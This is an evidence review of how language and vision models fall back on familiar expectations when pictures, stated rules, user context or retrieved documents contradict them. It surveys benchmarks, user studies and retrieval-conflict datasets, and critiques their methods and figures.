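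Seven of the eight models improved. GPT-5 went from 46.7% to 54.5%, Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than a point, and Gemma-3-12B lost 8 points. The kind of edit mattered more than the model:

| Kind of edit | Correct, edited picture alone | Change with the original beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing parts | 52.8% | −17.4 points |
| Counts | 17.0% | +12.1 points |
| Fashion logos | 29.5% | +9.9 points |
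| Everyday objects | 53.9% | +12.6 points |
| Brain scans | 34.6% | +7.8 points |

For counts, the share of expected answers fell by 20.3 points, but the share of correct answers rose by only 12.1 points. Other mistakes and unclear responses made up the remaining difference of about 8.3 points.

When also shown the original picture, InternVL3.5-8B fell from 31.0% to 1.2% on items with missing parts, though GPT-5 improved by 7.3 points. The researchers suggest that the original hurts performance on these items because it makes the normal object more prominent, or because comparing two pictures is harder. A model could also mix up the pictures and report a part that is present only in the original.

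Two features of the test make the gains hard to apply elsewhere. Adding the original picture also changed the task from describing one picture to comparing two. No condition paired two ordinary pictures, so the test would have overstated the ability of a model that always treated two pictures as different.

The prompts in the main tests also deliberately reminded the models of the usual fact before asking the question, which is the opposite of a warning. For example, GPT-5 scored 15.1% on edited counting pictures after such a reminder. It might have scored higher with a neutral prompt, although it also did very badly on the VLMBias animals without a reminder.

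Enlarging the important part of the picture raised average accuracy by 8.0 points for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but lowered it by 3.0 points for the six open-weight models. On counting, average accuracy fell by 3.1 points. The researchers knew where the edits were when they prepared the enlarged views, but a user who doesn't know what is wrong with a picture wouldn't know where to zoom.

### Stating a new rule

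*Beyond Perception Errors* introduces VLM-Fix, a test that states the deciding rule in full, so the model doesn't have to guess it. The test uses finished boards from noughts and crosses, Connect Four, Reversi, and Dots and Boxes. Each board comes with either the usual rule or its inverse (for example, a player with three in a row loses), and the model has to name the winner or the loser. The picture is the same under both rules, so a difference in accuracy can't come from the board being harder to see.

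Fourteen models averaged 67.1% under the usual rules and 52.5% under the inverted ones, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then replaced "winner" and "loser" with the made-up words KAP and POM. In Reversi, for instance, they told the model that the player with fewer pieces was KAP and asked who was KAP. In a third version, they added that KAP meant a favourable outcome and POM an unfavourable one.

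| Words for the outcome | Answering at once: usual rule | Answering at once: inverted rule | Reasoning first: usual rule | Reasoning first: inverted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner and loser | 67.1% | 52.5% | 85.0% | 74.1% |
| KAP and POM | 65.4% | 63.1% | 84.8% | 84.1% |
| KAP and POM, with good or bad meaning | 66.2% | 53.5% | 85.5% | 77.3% |

The gap nearly disappeared with made-up words, but it returned when those words were given a meaning. The models could therefore follow the inverted rule, but the idea of winning made them more likely to apply the familiar one. Asking directly which player had more or fewer pieces, or who had made a line, also left only a small gap, 71.0% against 68.8%.

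The scores give a rough estimate of how often a model applied the stated rule. Answering at once, GPT-5.2 scored 88.0% under the usual rules and 76.4% under the inverted ones. If it read 88.0% of the boards correctly, it would have scored 88.0% on the inverted games by always applying the stated rule and 12.0% by always applying the usual one. Its actual score suggests that it applied the stated rule about 85% of the time. Molmo2-4B, a small open model, scored 63.3% and 34.1%. It would have scored 36.7% on the inverted games by always applying the usual rule, so it apparently made almost no use of the stated one.

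The researchers tried a similar change of wording on VLMBias, and also turned the pictures upside down. They told the models to count the visible legs but report them as "ITEMs". All 14 models improved on the four kinds of counting question, and their average score rose from 11.6% to 20.7%. GPT-5.2's score on the animal pictures rose from 4.6% to 39.9%.

This seems to conflict with *CounterCount*, in which replacing "parrot" with "animal" made almost no difference. But the "ITEM" wording also added the word "visible", a small instruction to look, and turning the picture upside down may have made the animals harder to recognise. The test used only edited pictures, so it can't show whether the changes also made models miscount ordinary animals.

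### Training on one rule

Developers can also train a model on the unusual rule instead of explaining it in each prompt. The VLM-Fix paper tests this with two small Qwen models. Training only on the inverted rules raised accuracy on new boards with those rules but reduced accuracy under the usual rules to below the untrained model's. Training only on the usual rules had the reverse effect. This happened whether the models learned from worked answers or by trial and error with rewards, though trial and error reduced accuracy less.

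Training on both rules worked better. Models that practised noughts and crosses and Reversi under both rules improved under both at Connect Four and Dots and Boxes, which they hadn't practised. So a developer who trains a model only on conflict items may replace one habit with another, and this would look like a success on a test with no control items.

### When reasoning helps

VLM-Fix also shows how much the benefit of reasoning depends on the model. Average accuracy rose under both the usual and the inverted rules when models reasoned step by step, but an 11-point gap remained between the two, mostly because of smaller open models. With reasoning, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each averaged at least 98% under both rules.

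For some small models, reasoning made their reliance on the usual rule more obvious. With reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on Reversi rose from 61.3% to 85.8% under the usual rule but fell from 41.5% to 20.7% under the inverted one. It got better at working out who had more pieces, but it usually named that player as the winner under either rule.

Reasoning helped much less with edited pictures. Alzahrani and colleagues turned on reasoning mode for four open-weight models, two from the Qwen3.5 family and two from the Gemma-4 family, and let them write up to 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. Accuracy on the edited pictures rose by an average of 3.8 points with multiple-choice questions and 4.6 points when the models completed a sentence. These figures come from a single run with some randomness in the answers, so the result for any one model is uncertain. They didn't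 test reasoning mode on the two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, which may benefit more.

The difference may arise because a written rule stays in the prompt, where a model can reread it word for word while it reasons. If a model has already mistaken a picture of a five-legged dog for one of an ordinary dog, further reasoning may only build on that mistake. But the two tests used different models, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation. Longer reasoning isn't always better with pictures either, since accuracy on VLMBias rose with the length of the reasoning only up to a point.

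### Layers of help with the car-wash question

Jo tested facts and structured reasoning separately and together on the car-wash question, with the car wash 100 metres away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered it 20 times with each of six prompts. Whenever it got the question wrong, Jo then asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?"

| What the prompt contained | "Drive" at first | Changed to "drive" after the follow-up |
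|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| The role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| The role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 | 14 of 14 |
| The role and four reasoning steps | 17 of 20 | 2 of 3 |
| The role, the steps and the facts | 19 of 20 | 0 of 1 |
| All of these and background notes | 20 of 20 | |

The facts were that a user called Sarah was at home and had a 2022 Honda Civic parked in the driveway. The four steps were to give the situation, task, action and result. They contained no facts about the car but worked much better than the details about Sarah.

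Jo traces the effect to the second step. In all 17 correct responses, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, then recommended driving. In the three wrong ones, it described the task as getting the person there.

Jo also attributes a further 10 points to the facts and 5 to the background notes. These figures amount to two trials and one trial out of 20, so either could easily be due to chance. The finding that models recover less well from a mistake after structured reasoning needs the same caution, because it is based on four wrong answers.

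When the model hadn't used the four steps, the follow-up question worked in 53 of 54 cases. This is encouraging for ordinary use, but Jo acknowledges that the question is leading, and only someone who has already spotted the mistake would ask it. A model might also give way to any objection, including a wrong one. To check this, a tester could challenge correct advice to walk to a bakery.

### The same steps inside a long prompt

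Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "drive" far less often when the four steps were part of a real product's instructions. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo compared two prompts that both contained the steps. With the short one, which had about ten lines, the model answered "drive" in all 20 trials and then in all 100 of a second run. The long one had more than 60 lines and came from InterviewMate, which coaches people during job interviews. This prompt also told the model to play a job candidate, lead with specifics, quote figures exactly and keep most answers to between 30 and 60 words. With it, the model answered "drive" in none of 20 trials using one candidate's profile and in six of 20 using another's.

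Jo's explanation is that the longer prompt made the model answer before it reasoned. In a separate trial, the response opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, stated that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. A language model writes its response in order, so reasoning can't influence an answer that comes before it.

That trial doesn't seem typical. With the first profile, none of the 20 responses mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. With the second, seven did, but only two of those seven recommended driving. So in most cases the model never reached the right answer, rather than reaching it too late.

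The word limit may have left too little room for four steps, or playing a job candidate may have kept the model from treating the question as a practical one. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the two prompts differ in many ways. Testing the long prompt without the word limit, and then without the instruction to lead with specifics, would begin to separate them. The result still shows that a prompt that works perfectly by itself can fail in a real product. Jo withdrew an earlier suggestion that the first study supported InterviewMate's design.

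Both studies used a single question and had no control items, so the steps may have worked partly by making Claude more likely to recommend driving in general.

### Warnings and facts in ordinary use

A warning and a stated fact can both raise a model's score on conflict items, but only the fact helps the model tell which answer is right. Suppose someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive if the car is at home and walk if it is already at the car wash. Adding "this may be a trick question" doesn't indicate where the car is, and might just make the model more inclined to say "drive" in both cases. Adding "my car is in the driveway" or "my car is already there" does indicate this, so a model that uses such facts will be right more often on both halves of a matched pair.

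Ordinary users are also more likely to state a fact than to give a warning. People usually warn a model about a trick only if they know there is one, but they may mention where the car is without suspecting that it matters. A test that leaves out such details may underestimate how well a model does in conversation. But the Sarah's Honda experiment shows that the model may still ignore them, and neither that experiment nor VLM-Fix measures how often people would supply the deciding fact unprompted.

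Pictures are different because the missing fact is often the answer itself. A user who knows that a dog in a picture has five legs doesn't need to ask how many it has. But the user can state a purpose, such as checking an advertisement for extra limbs. By doing so, the user tells the model what kind of mistake to look for, which is more specific than the warning in *CounterCount* and might help more. It might also lead the model to report extra limbs that aren't there, so a test would need to include ordinary advertisements as well as faulty ones.

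## What real users tell a model

People who ask a model about their own plans know what they want to do, can give background and can question an odd answer. In Jo's test, a pointed follow-up question nearly always got the model to change its answer about the car wash. Users can also discover some mistakes when they act on the answer, for example by walking to a car wash and arriving without the car. If these safeguards work well, a model could fail most conflict items in a test and still rarely mislead anyone.

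Context helps only if the user knows which fact matters and states it, and the model uses it. If the answer is still wrong, the user has to notice. Any of these steps can fail. In Jo's test, for example, the model still usually recommended walking when the only help it got was a few facts about the parked car.

Several teams have recorded what people tell a model. None of the main studies used conflict items, so they give only indirect evidence about cases like the five-legged dog and the car wash.

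### What people left out of medical conversations

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios; in one, a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants played the patient, chose a level of care on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind their choice. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions for each scenario. Three groups each consulted one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

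When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as these users at choosing the level of care and better at naming conditions.

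The drop from 94.9% happened in two stages. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, which accounts for roughly 26 points of the drop. At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions. The scoring may exaggerate this second loss, because it counted an answer as correct if it included any relevant condition, which favours longer lists.

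To find out why the models missed conditions, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed. Participants added symptoms later in seven of those 16, sometimes because the model asked. In one conversation about gallstones, the participant never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Participants had the symptoms in writing and didn't need to observe them, but the scenarios also contained irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history, so people without medical training had to decide which details to pass on.

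In two conversations with GPT-4o, participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care, which was correct because the scenario described bleeding around the brain. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. A headache is usually harmless, so rest may have been the expected answer, and one word may have been enough to change it. The missing word doesn't fully excuse the second answer, because the doctors' list for this scenario also included meningitis, which the symptoms in both messages could suggest. The messages also differed slightly in other wording, and the researchers present the pair as an example of inconsistency.

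In one transcript, Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, and the participant steered the conversation to the right conclusion. But extra context didn't always help. In two conversations, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia".

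The study's participants received £2.25 to act out someone else's illness, and a person who is really in pain might describe it more fully. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are old. Newer models would probably score higher when given the full scenarios, but they would still have to ask about any symptom a user left out, and Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether their users would do better too.

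### When the model asks the questions

Asking users for more information does seem to help. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google study in which 13,917 Fitbit app users discussed their own symptoms with an AI agent. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of the agent, all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information with follow-up questions or a longer conversation. The researchers then checked whether the agent's five suggested diagnoses included the one the user later reported getting from a healthcare provider.

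All four of these versions were significantly more accurate than the user-led one. The two that worked from standard medical questions were right in 77.5% of cases, and the two that chose their own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Breda and colleagues report that the four averaged "27.57% higher accuracy" than the user-led version. The user-led version was therefore right in roughly 47% of cases if they mean percentage points, or 59% if they mean a relative increase.

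People often have useful information that they don't volunteer but will give when asked. Asking is easier in medicine because doctors have long known to ask when a pain started, where it is and what makes it worse. There is no standard list of questions for errands that would include asking where the person's car is.

Without such a list, a model has to recognise for itself that something is missing. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests this with an assistant for drivers that can plan routes, change the car's settings and send emails, while another language model plays the driver. In 50 of the 240 tasks, the request is deliberately ambiguous. For instance, the driver might ask to go to Paris when there are several routes. The assistant should ask which one the driver wants only if it can't find the answer itself, for example in a stored preference for the fastest route. It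 fails if it asks unnecessarily, or if it guesses and does the wrong thing.

The researchers ran each task three times. A selection of the models shows how much less reliable they were on the ambiguous tasks:

| Model | Ordinary tasks: right all three times | Ambiguous tasks: right at least once | Ambiguous tasks: right all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 68% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 70% | 42% |
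| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 66% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 68% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 46% | 22% |

Kirmayr and colleagues found that about 90% of GPT-5's failures on the ambiguous tasks came from acting before it had gathered enough information. These failures include asking the driver too soon as well as guessing, so the scores don't show how often models fail to ask a necessary question. The researchers also checked five runs of GPT-5 and found that errors by the simulated driver alone had prevented a perfect record on four of the 50 ambiguous tasks. The models tested are older than the best ones available in late 2026.

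On a conflict item, a model may be even less likely to ask for clarification. A list of three routes to Paris makes it clear that the driver has to choose, whereas the car-wash question looks complete because "walk" seems to answer it. One wrong answer that Wu and colleagues reproduce gives three reasons for walking, then offers to help organise the rest of the user's day, without asking about the car.

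### Benchmark questions turned into conversations

The study by Bean and colleagues covered only illness, and its participants had to select from a long description. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used something closer to an ordinary test. Participants answered 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a widely used benchmark, with the help of GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They saw each question in full, could put it to the model however they liked, and earned 10 cents for each correct answer.

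Only 34% of the conversations went the way a benchmark assumes, with the person entering the question almost word for word, the model answering, and the person submitting that answer. People using GPT-4o were less accurate than the model alone on 57% of the questions and more accurate on 15%. People using Llama-3.1-8B were less accurate than that model alone on 39% and more accurate on 44%. GPT-4o's average lead over Llama-3.1-8B shrank from 25 points when the models worked alone to between 5 and 9 points when people used them.

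To see how people introduced errors, the researchers looked at questions that GPT-4o on its own had answered correctly 50 times out of 50. In more than 300 conversations, people still ended up with the wrong answer to one of these questions. GPT-4o had given the right answer in 36% of those conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. People had often asked a related but different question, for instance by leaving out a number needed to solve a mathematics problem.

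People also sometimes reached the right answer to questions that a model alone got right less than 10% of the time. In nearly half of these conversations, the model gave the correct answer at some point, so the way the person asked may have helped. In the rest, the person chose the right answer without getting it from the model. These figures cover only conversations that ended with the right answer, so they can't show how often people succeed when a model alone would probably fail.

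The results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that people help most when a model makes mistakes they can see. That is encouraging for conflict items, because many of them are easy for people. Most people know, for example, that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. But someone who can't solve a university mathematics problem has little chance of catching a subtle error in the solution, and in early trials of the study most people accepted the model's first answer to such questions.

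### Whether people notice a wrong answer

People who know that a car has to be at the car wash may not think of it when it matters. In Rapidata's poll, 28.5% of people chose "walk", and unless they pressed the wrong button, they would have had no reason to object to a model that gave the same answer. People are also more likely to ask a model when they are unsure of the answer or don't want to check for themselves, which is when they are least likely to spot a mistake.

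In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people searched for information with a chatbot whose first answer was sometimes wrong. Those who trusted chatbots more did better when the first answer was right and worse when it was wrong. The users who most need a warning may therefore be the least inclined to look for a problem.

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. The study covers cases in which the user stated a position and the assistant disputed or endorsed it. It used a language model to judge whether the assistant was right, and separately classified whether the user's next message pushed back.

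| What the assistant did | Users who pushed back when it was right | Users who pushed back when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed the user's position | 19% | 24% |
| Endorsed the user's position | 7% | 12% |

If people reliably noticed errors, they should have objected much more often when the assistant was wrong than when it was right. The real difference may be larger than the table shows. When a different model judged who was right in a smaller sample of disputes, users pushed back 14% of the time when the assistant was right and 27% when it was wrong. The figures also leave out people who stopped replying, some of whom may have noticed the error. In a check on another dataset, the model that labelled pushback detected only about 45% of the disagreements.

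These conversations differ from conflict items in whether the user is mistaken. When an assistant wrongly endorses someone's position, that person is mistaken too, so one would expect the two to agree. Someone with a dirty car at home knows where it is. They might overlook that its location matters, but they could answer at once if a model asked.

### What full context would change

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested how comparisons between models would change if users provided all the relevant background. They started with 3,580 questions from five datasets used to evaluate language models and classified about 18% as missing essential information. Many more were open-ended or depended on personal preferences. They kept 1,881 questions for which three models agreed that more context was needed.

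They then added that context as follow-up questions and answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", a follow-up might be whether the person has hypertension, with the answer yes. Language models wrote an average of about nine follow-ups per question, and human checkers judged about 76% of a sample important.

People and language models compared pairs of responses with and without the context. When the human raters and the models being compared both had the context, agreement among the raters rose by 3.0 to 8.7 points, depending on the pair of models, but only the largest increase was statistically significant. Agreement among the language-model judges rose by 2.7 to 10.9 points, and all of those increases were significant.

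Context also reversed some rankings. Without it, human raters preferred Gemini-1.5-Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%, with the rest ties. When both the models and the raters had the context, the raters preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. When only the raters had it, they still preferred Gemini-1.5-Flash, by 51% to 41%. The human raters' reversal therefore depended on the models having the context, apparently because GPT-4o made better use of it. The language-model judges switched to GPT-4o even when the responses hadn't changed.

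The human results come from at most 100 questions per pair and measure preference rather than correctness. Still, a model that answers questions well without background information may not be the best at using that information when it's provided. Testing models on conflict items without context could be misleading in the same way. The experiment doesn't show how large this effect is in practice, because real users rarely volunteer nine relevant facts about themselves.

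### Simulated users are a poor substitute

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model play the user, as in CAR-bench. Comparisons with real people show that the results can be misleading. When Bean and colleagues repeated their medical study with GPT-4o as the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for people, and had difficulty with different scenarios than people did.

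Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 customer-service tasks. An agent based on GPT-5.2 handled requests about flights and online orders. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The simulated customers tended to be more cooperative and to give their details all at once. A person might open by asking for help with a return, while a simulator would add a full name, email address, order number and date. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it played a customer, and GPT-4o's messages were polite about three times as often.

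Simulated users don't always make a task easier. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave 18 shopping tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They had sorted the tasks by how often an agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated shopper. With Americans, the agent succeeded only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five simulated runs, but 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five. Luck could explain part of the improvement on the failed tasks, because an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Each difficulty level also had only three tasks.

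Results also varied between groups of real users. Among the American participants, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. An average over all users can therefore hide the groups that conversation helps least.

Huang's results complicate the claim that simulated users are too agreeable, because four of the five simulators pushed back more often than real users. The main one, based on a GPT-6 model, objected to 49% of incorrect challenges and 21% of correct ones, so it behaved more like a fact-checker than a typical user. It sometimes corrected the position it was supposed to hold. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because the studies differ in their tasks, models and measures.

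Either tendency would be a problem for conflict items. A simulator that has the right answer may correct a mistake that a real person would miss. If it has the same prior as the tested model, it may accept advice to walk to the car wash when a real car owner would reject it.

### The missing experiment

No study on arXiv, the main preprint server for AI research, seems to give conflict items to real users in conversation, though one may have appeared elsewhere. Such a study would not be hard to design.

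Participants would need a goal and a situation, but no question to copy. For the car-wash item, they could see a short film of a dirty car in a driveway and a map showing a car wash 50 metres away, then use a chatbot to plan how to get the car cleaned. The control group would see the same film, but with the car already at the car wash. Most of the other tasks should be ordinary, so that participants don't learn to expect a trick. To test questions about pictures, participants could check a set of advertisements before printing, one of which shows a hand with an extra finger, and decide for themselves what to ask.

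The researchers would record whether each person mentioned the deciding fact, whether the model asked for it, the model's first answer, whether the person objected, and what the person finally did. They should also give the model the standard test question without a user, to see how much conversation changes the results. Suppose the model fails the standard question 80 times in 100. With users, its first answer might be wrong in 50 of 100 conversations, and 35 of those users might notice and correct it. That would leave 15 people with bad advice, far fewer than the 80 the test score suggests. But if only 5 of the 50 noticed, 45 would be left with bad advice, and most of the improvement over the test would come from the context people gave at the start.

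The control group would show whether people also talk the model out of correct answers. Recruiting some participants who know little about the subject would matter too, because people who already know the answer have less reason to ask.

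## How often ordinary inputs contradict the prior

Giving the expected answer is a mistake only when the input contradicts the expectation. If a model makes this mistake on half of all such conflict items, it makes 250 errors in 1,000 inputs when 50% of the inputs are conflicts, as in many tests, but only 5 when 1% are. A score on conflict items therefore means little for a particular use without an estimate of how often conflicts occur there.

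It's hard to measure how often photographs or errands contradict a model's expectations, because someone would have to work out what the model expected in each case. Documents are easier, since a tester can ask a model a question, record the answer, and check whether a document contradicts it. Studies usually count any contradiction as a conflict, even if the document is wrong. Developers have a practical reason to measure conflicts with documents, because many products use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches the web or a private collection and adds what it finds to the prompt before the model answers.

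### DRUID: evidence from real searches

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured conflicts in the results of real web searches. They collected 1,329 fact-checked claims, such as the rumour that coloured blocks on toothpaste tubes show whether the ingredients are safe. For each claim, they took the summary from the fact-checking article and up to four passages from Google and Bing results. Annotators judged whether each passage supported the claim, refuted it or did neither.

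The resulting dataset, DRUID, has 5,490 pairs of a claim and a piece of evidence. The evidence refutes the claim in 1,760 pairs and supports it in 909. In about half of the pairs, the evidence is too weak or unclear to settle whether the claim is true.

The researchers compared DRUID with two synthetic datasets. CounterFact has short false claims, such as "Geoffrey Hinton works for the BBC", with evidence that either repeats the claim or gives the correct fact. ConflictQA has claims that Llama 2 produced from memory, each with one passage that supports it and one that contradicts it. A language model wrote many of these passages.

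To find the conflicts, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each claim was true without showing it any evidence. Its answer conflicted with 97.4% of the evidence in CounterFact, 71.2% in ConflictQA and 58.1% in DRUID. They concluded that such conflicts are "rare in retrieved data". Augenstein, one of the researchers, repeats the phrase in a 2025 keynote, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*.

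But 58.1% is not rare, and it isn't the rate for the whole dataset either. Each of the three figures covers only one kind of evidence, the kind with more conflicts. An appendix gives the rest:

| Share of evidence that conflicts with Llama's answer | Supporting evidence | Refuting evidence | Both kinds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 97.4% | 2.6% | 50.0% |
| ConflictQA | 28.8% | 71.2% | 50.0% |
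| DRUID | 58.1% | 7.1% | 24.5% |

In the synthetic datasets, half the passages conflict with the model's answer by design, because each claim has one passage for it and one against it. In DRUID, about a quarter of the pairs with clear evidence conflict, or 12% of all 5,490 pairs. For Pythia 6.9B, the other model in the study, the rate was about 29% of the clear evidence. Conflicts are far more common in DRUID than five-legged dogs are in ordinary photographs, but about half as common as in the synthetic datasets.

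DRUID's claims also aren't a sample of what people ask. Fact-checkers choose claims that someone has reason to doubt, and the researchers then balanced true, false and half-true claims as far as they could. Without evidence, Llama called about 80% of the claims in the clear pairs false. A model that called every claim false would have conflicted with the evidence in the 34% of clear pairs where the evidence supports the claim. So some of the 58.1% may come from a general suspicion of claims that sound like rumours rather than from particular wrong beliefs.

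### Whether models use real evidence

Hagström and colleagues also measured how much the evidence changed each model's answer. They recorded the probabilities of "true", "false" and "none" with and without the evidence, and expressed each change as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. They counted changes that agree with the evidence as positive and the others as negative. Each published score is the sum of the three shares, so it can range from −3 to 3.

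One CounterFact claim, for example, is that the Danish Outdoor Council has its headquarters in Perth, but according to the evidence they are in Copenhagen. When Llama was given the evidence, its probability for "false" rose from 0.69 to 0.84, which is 48% of the way to 1. Its probability for "true" fell 93% of the way to 0, and its probability for "none" fell 12% of the way. These three fractions add up to about 1.5.

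A negative score means that the model moved away from the evidence, which the researchers call context-repulsion. This happened on average with ConflictQA's refuting evidence but rarely with DRUID's clear evidence. Llama's average scores were:

| | Supporting evidence | Refuting evidence | All evidence, tuned prompt | All evidence, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 1.10 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
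| ConflictQA | 1.65 | −0.22 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| DRUID | 0.39 | 1.28 | 0.84 | 0.34 |

The last two columns weaken the comparison. The researchers chose the tuned prompt because it worked best on 390 samples from DRUID, and its three worked examples include fact-checked claims. With a plain prompt and no examples, Llama used evidence from DRUID less than evidence from either synthetic dataset. The tuned prompt also asked whether the evidence supported the claim, not whether the claim was true, and the first question is easier to answer without relying on a prior.

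Averages can also hide individual failures. One claim was that carbon dioxide is building up in the atmosphere faster than at any time in the past 50,000 years. The claim was accurate according to the evidence, but Llama's probability for "true" fell from 0.67 to 0.26.

The appendix also allows a rough estimate of the prior-following rate. Llama's first answer conflicted with 653 pieces of clear DRUID evidence. After being given the evidence, it gave the opposite answer to the one the evidence supported in 154 cases. Even if all 154 came from the 653 conflicts, the prior-following rate would be 24%. The same calculation gives at most 35% for ConflictQA and almost zero for CounterFact, so a model can appear to follow its prior more or less often on synthetic conflicts than on real ones.

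### Real conflicts and altered documents

Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, used real documents to correct models' factual errors. They first asked each question without a document, then dropped the questions that the model got right and those where the document did not contradict its answer. They asked the remaining questions again with the document. In one case, a model had answered that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, and the document gave the correct answer, cholera.

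Across six sets of questions, Llama2-7B kept its old answer in an average of 1.6% of conflicts and Mixtral-8x7B in 2.2%. These rates are far below those Longpre and colleagues had found with altered passages, which reached 75%. But both newer models still gave some other wrong answer in about a fifth of the conflicts.

Conflicts were common, though. For Mixtral, they made up 39% of the questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. The model kept its old answer in 1.7% of these conflicts, or about 0.7% of all questions, and gave another wrong answer to about 8%. In this setting, it misread the document much more often than it stuck to its prior.

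Weak priors may be part of the reason. A model's wrong answer about Tesla's illness is probably a guess, whereas its expectation that a dog has four legs has been confirmed many times in training. Longpre and colleagues also challenged a well-known fact when they replaced Germany with another country. The low rates that Kortukov and colleagues found therefore don't contradict the high failure rates on edited pictures.

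The prior still had some influence. Models were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it also appeared in the document. For example, a model that had named Beyoncé as the main performer at a Super Bowl might keep that answer after reading that Coldplay headlined the show with Beyoncé as a guest. The researchers tested this by adding the model's old answer after the document, under the label "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, Llama2-7B then kept its old answer in 12.5% of conflicts, up from 1.4%.

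This study assumed a perfect search, in which every question came with one relevant document that contained the right answer. DRUID shows that real searches often return worse results.

Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, compared real and altered documents directly. They also reported much higher conflict rates than Kortukov and colleagues. Llama2-7B had conflicts on 82% of their Natural Questions items, compared with 54% in the Kortukov study. The two teams used different prompts, ways of marking answers and definitions of conflict. Yuan and colleagues counted every question that a model couldn't answer unaided, so a model that knew almost nothing had a conflict nearly every time. OPT-6.7B, an older model, had a rate of 99%, but much of that rate reflects ignorance rather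 than a firm expectation that a document could contradict.

They showed why the conflict rate matters with a method called context-aware decoding. It compares a model's predictions with and without the document and exaggerates the difference, which pushes the model toward the document. The results for LLaMA2-13B were:

| Type of item | Ordinary answers correct | With context-aware decoding | Change |
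|---|---|---|---|
| Real documents, conflict | 38.5% | 40.5% | +2.1 points |
| Altered documents, conflict | 61.7% | 68.8% | +7.1 points |
| Real documents, no conflict | 73.1% | 67.5% | −5.6 points |

On real documents, the method produces a net gain only if more than about 73% of the items are conflicts. A developer who had tested it on altered documents would estimate that threshold at about 44%. If the true rate were 60%, the developer would expect to gain 2 points but would lose 1.

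The table also shows that real conflicts were harder than altered ones, even for the ordinary model. Yuan and colleagues suggest that real conflicts may be more nuanced. The way the real conflicts were selected probably contributed, because questions that a model can't answer unaided tend to be difficult, while an altered document can concern an easy question.

Their own method tries to detect conflicts as the model writes. For each possible next word, it measures how surprising the word is given the document, and checks whether that is much higher or lower than the model's uncertainty without the document would suggest. It then adjusts the prediction accordingly. The method gained 1.4 points on real conflicts and lost 0.7 elsewhere.

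### What newer models do

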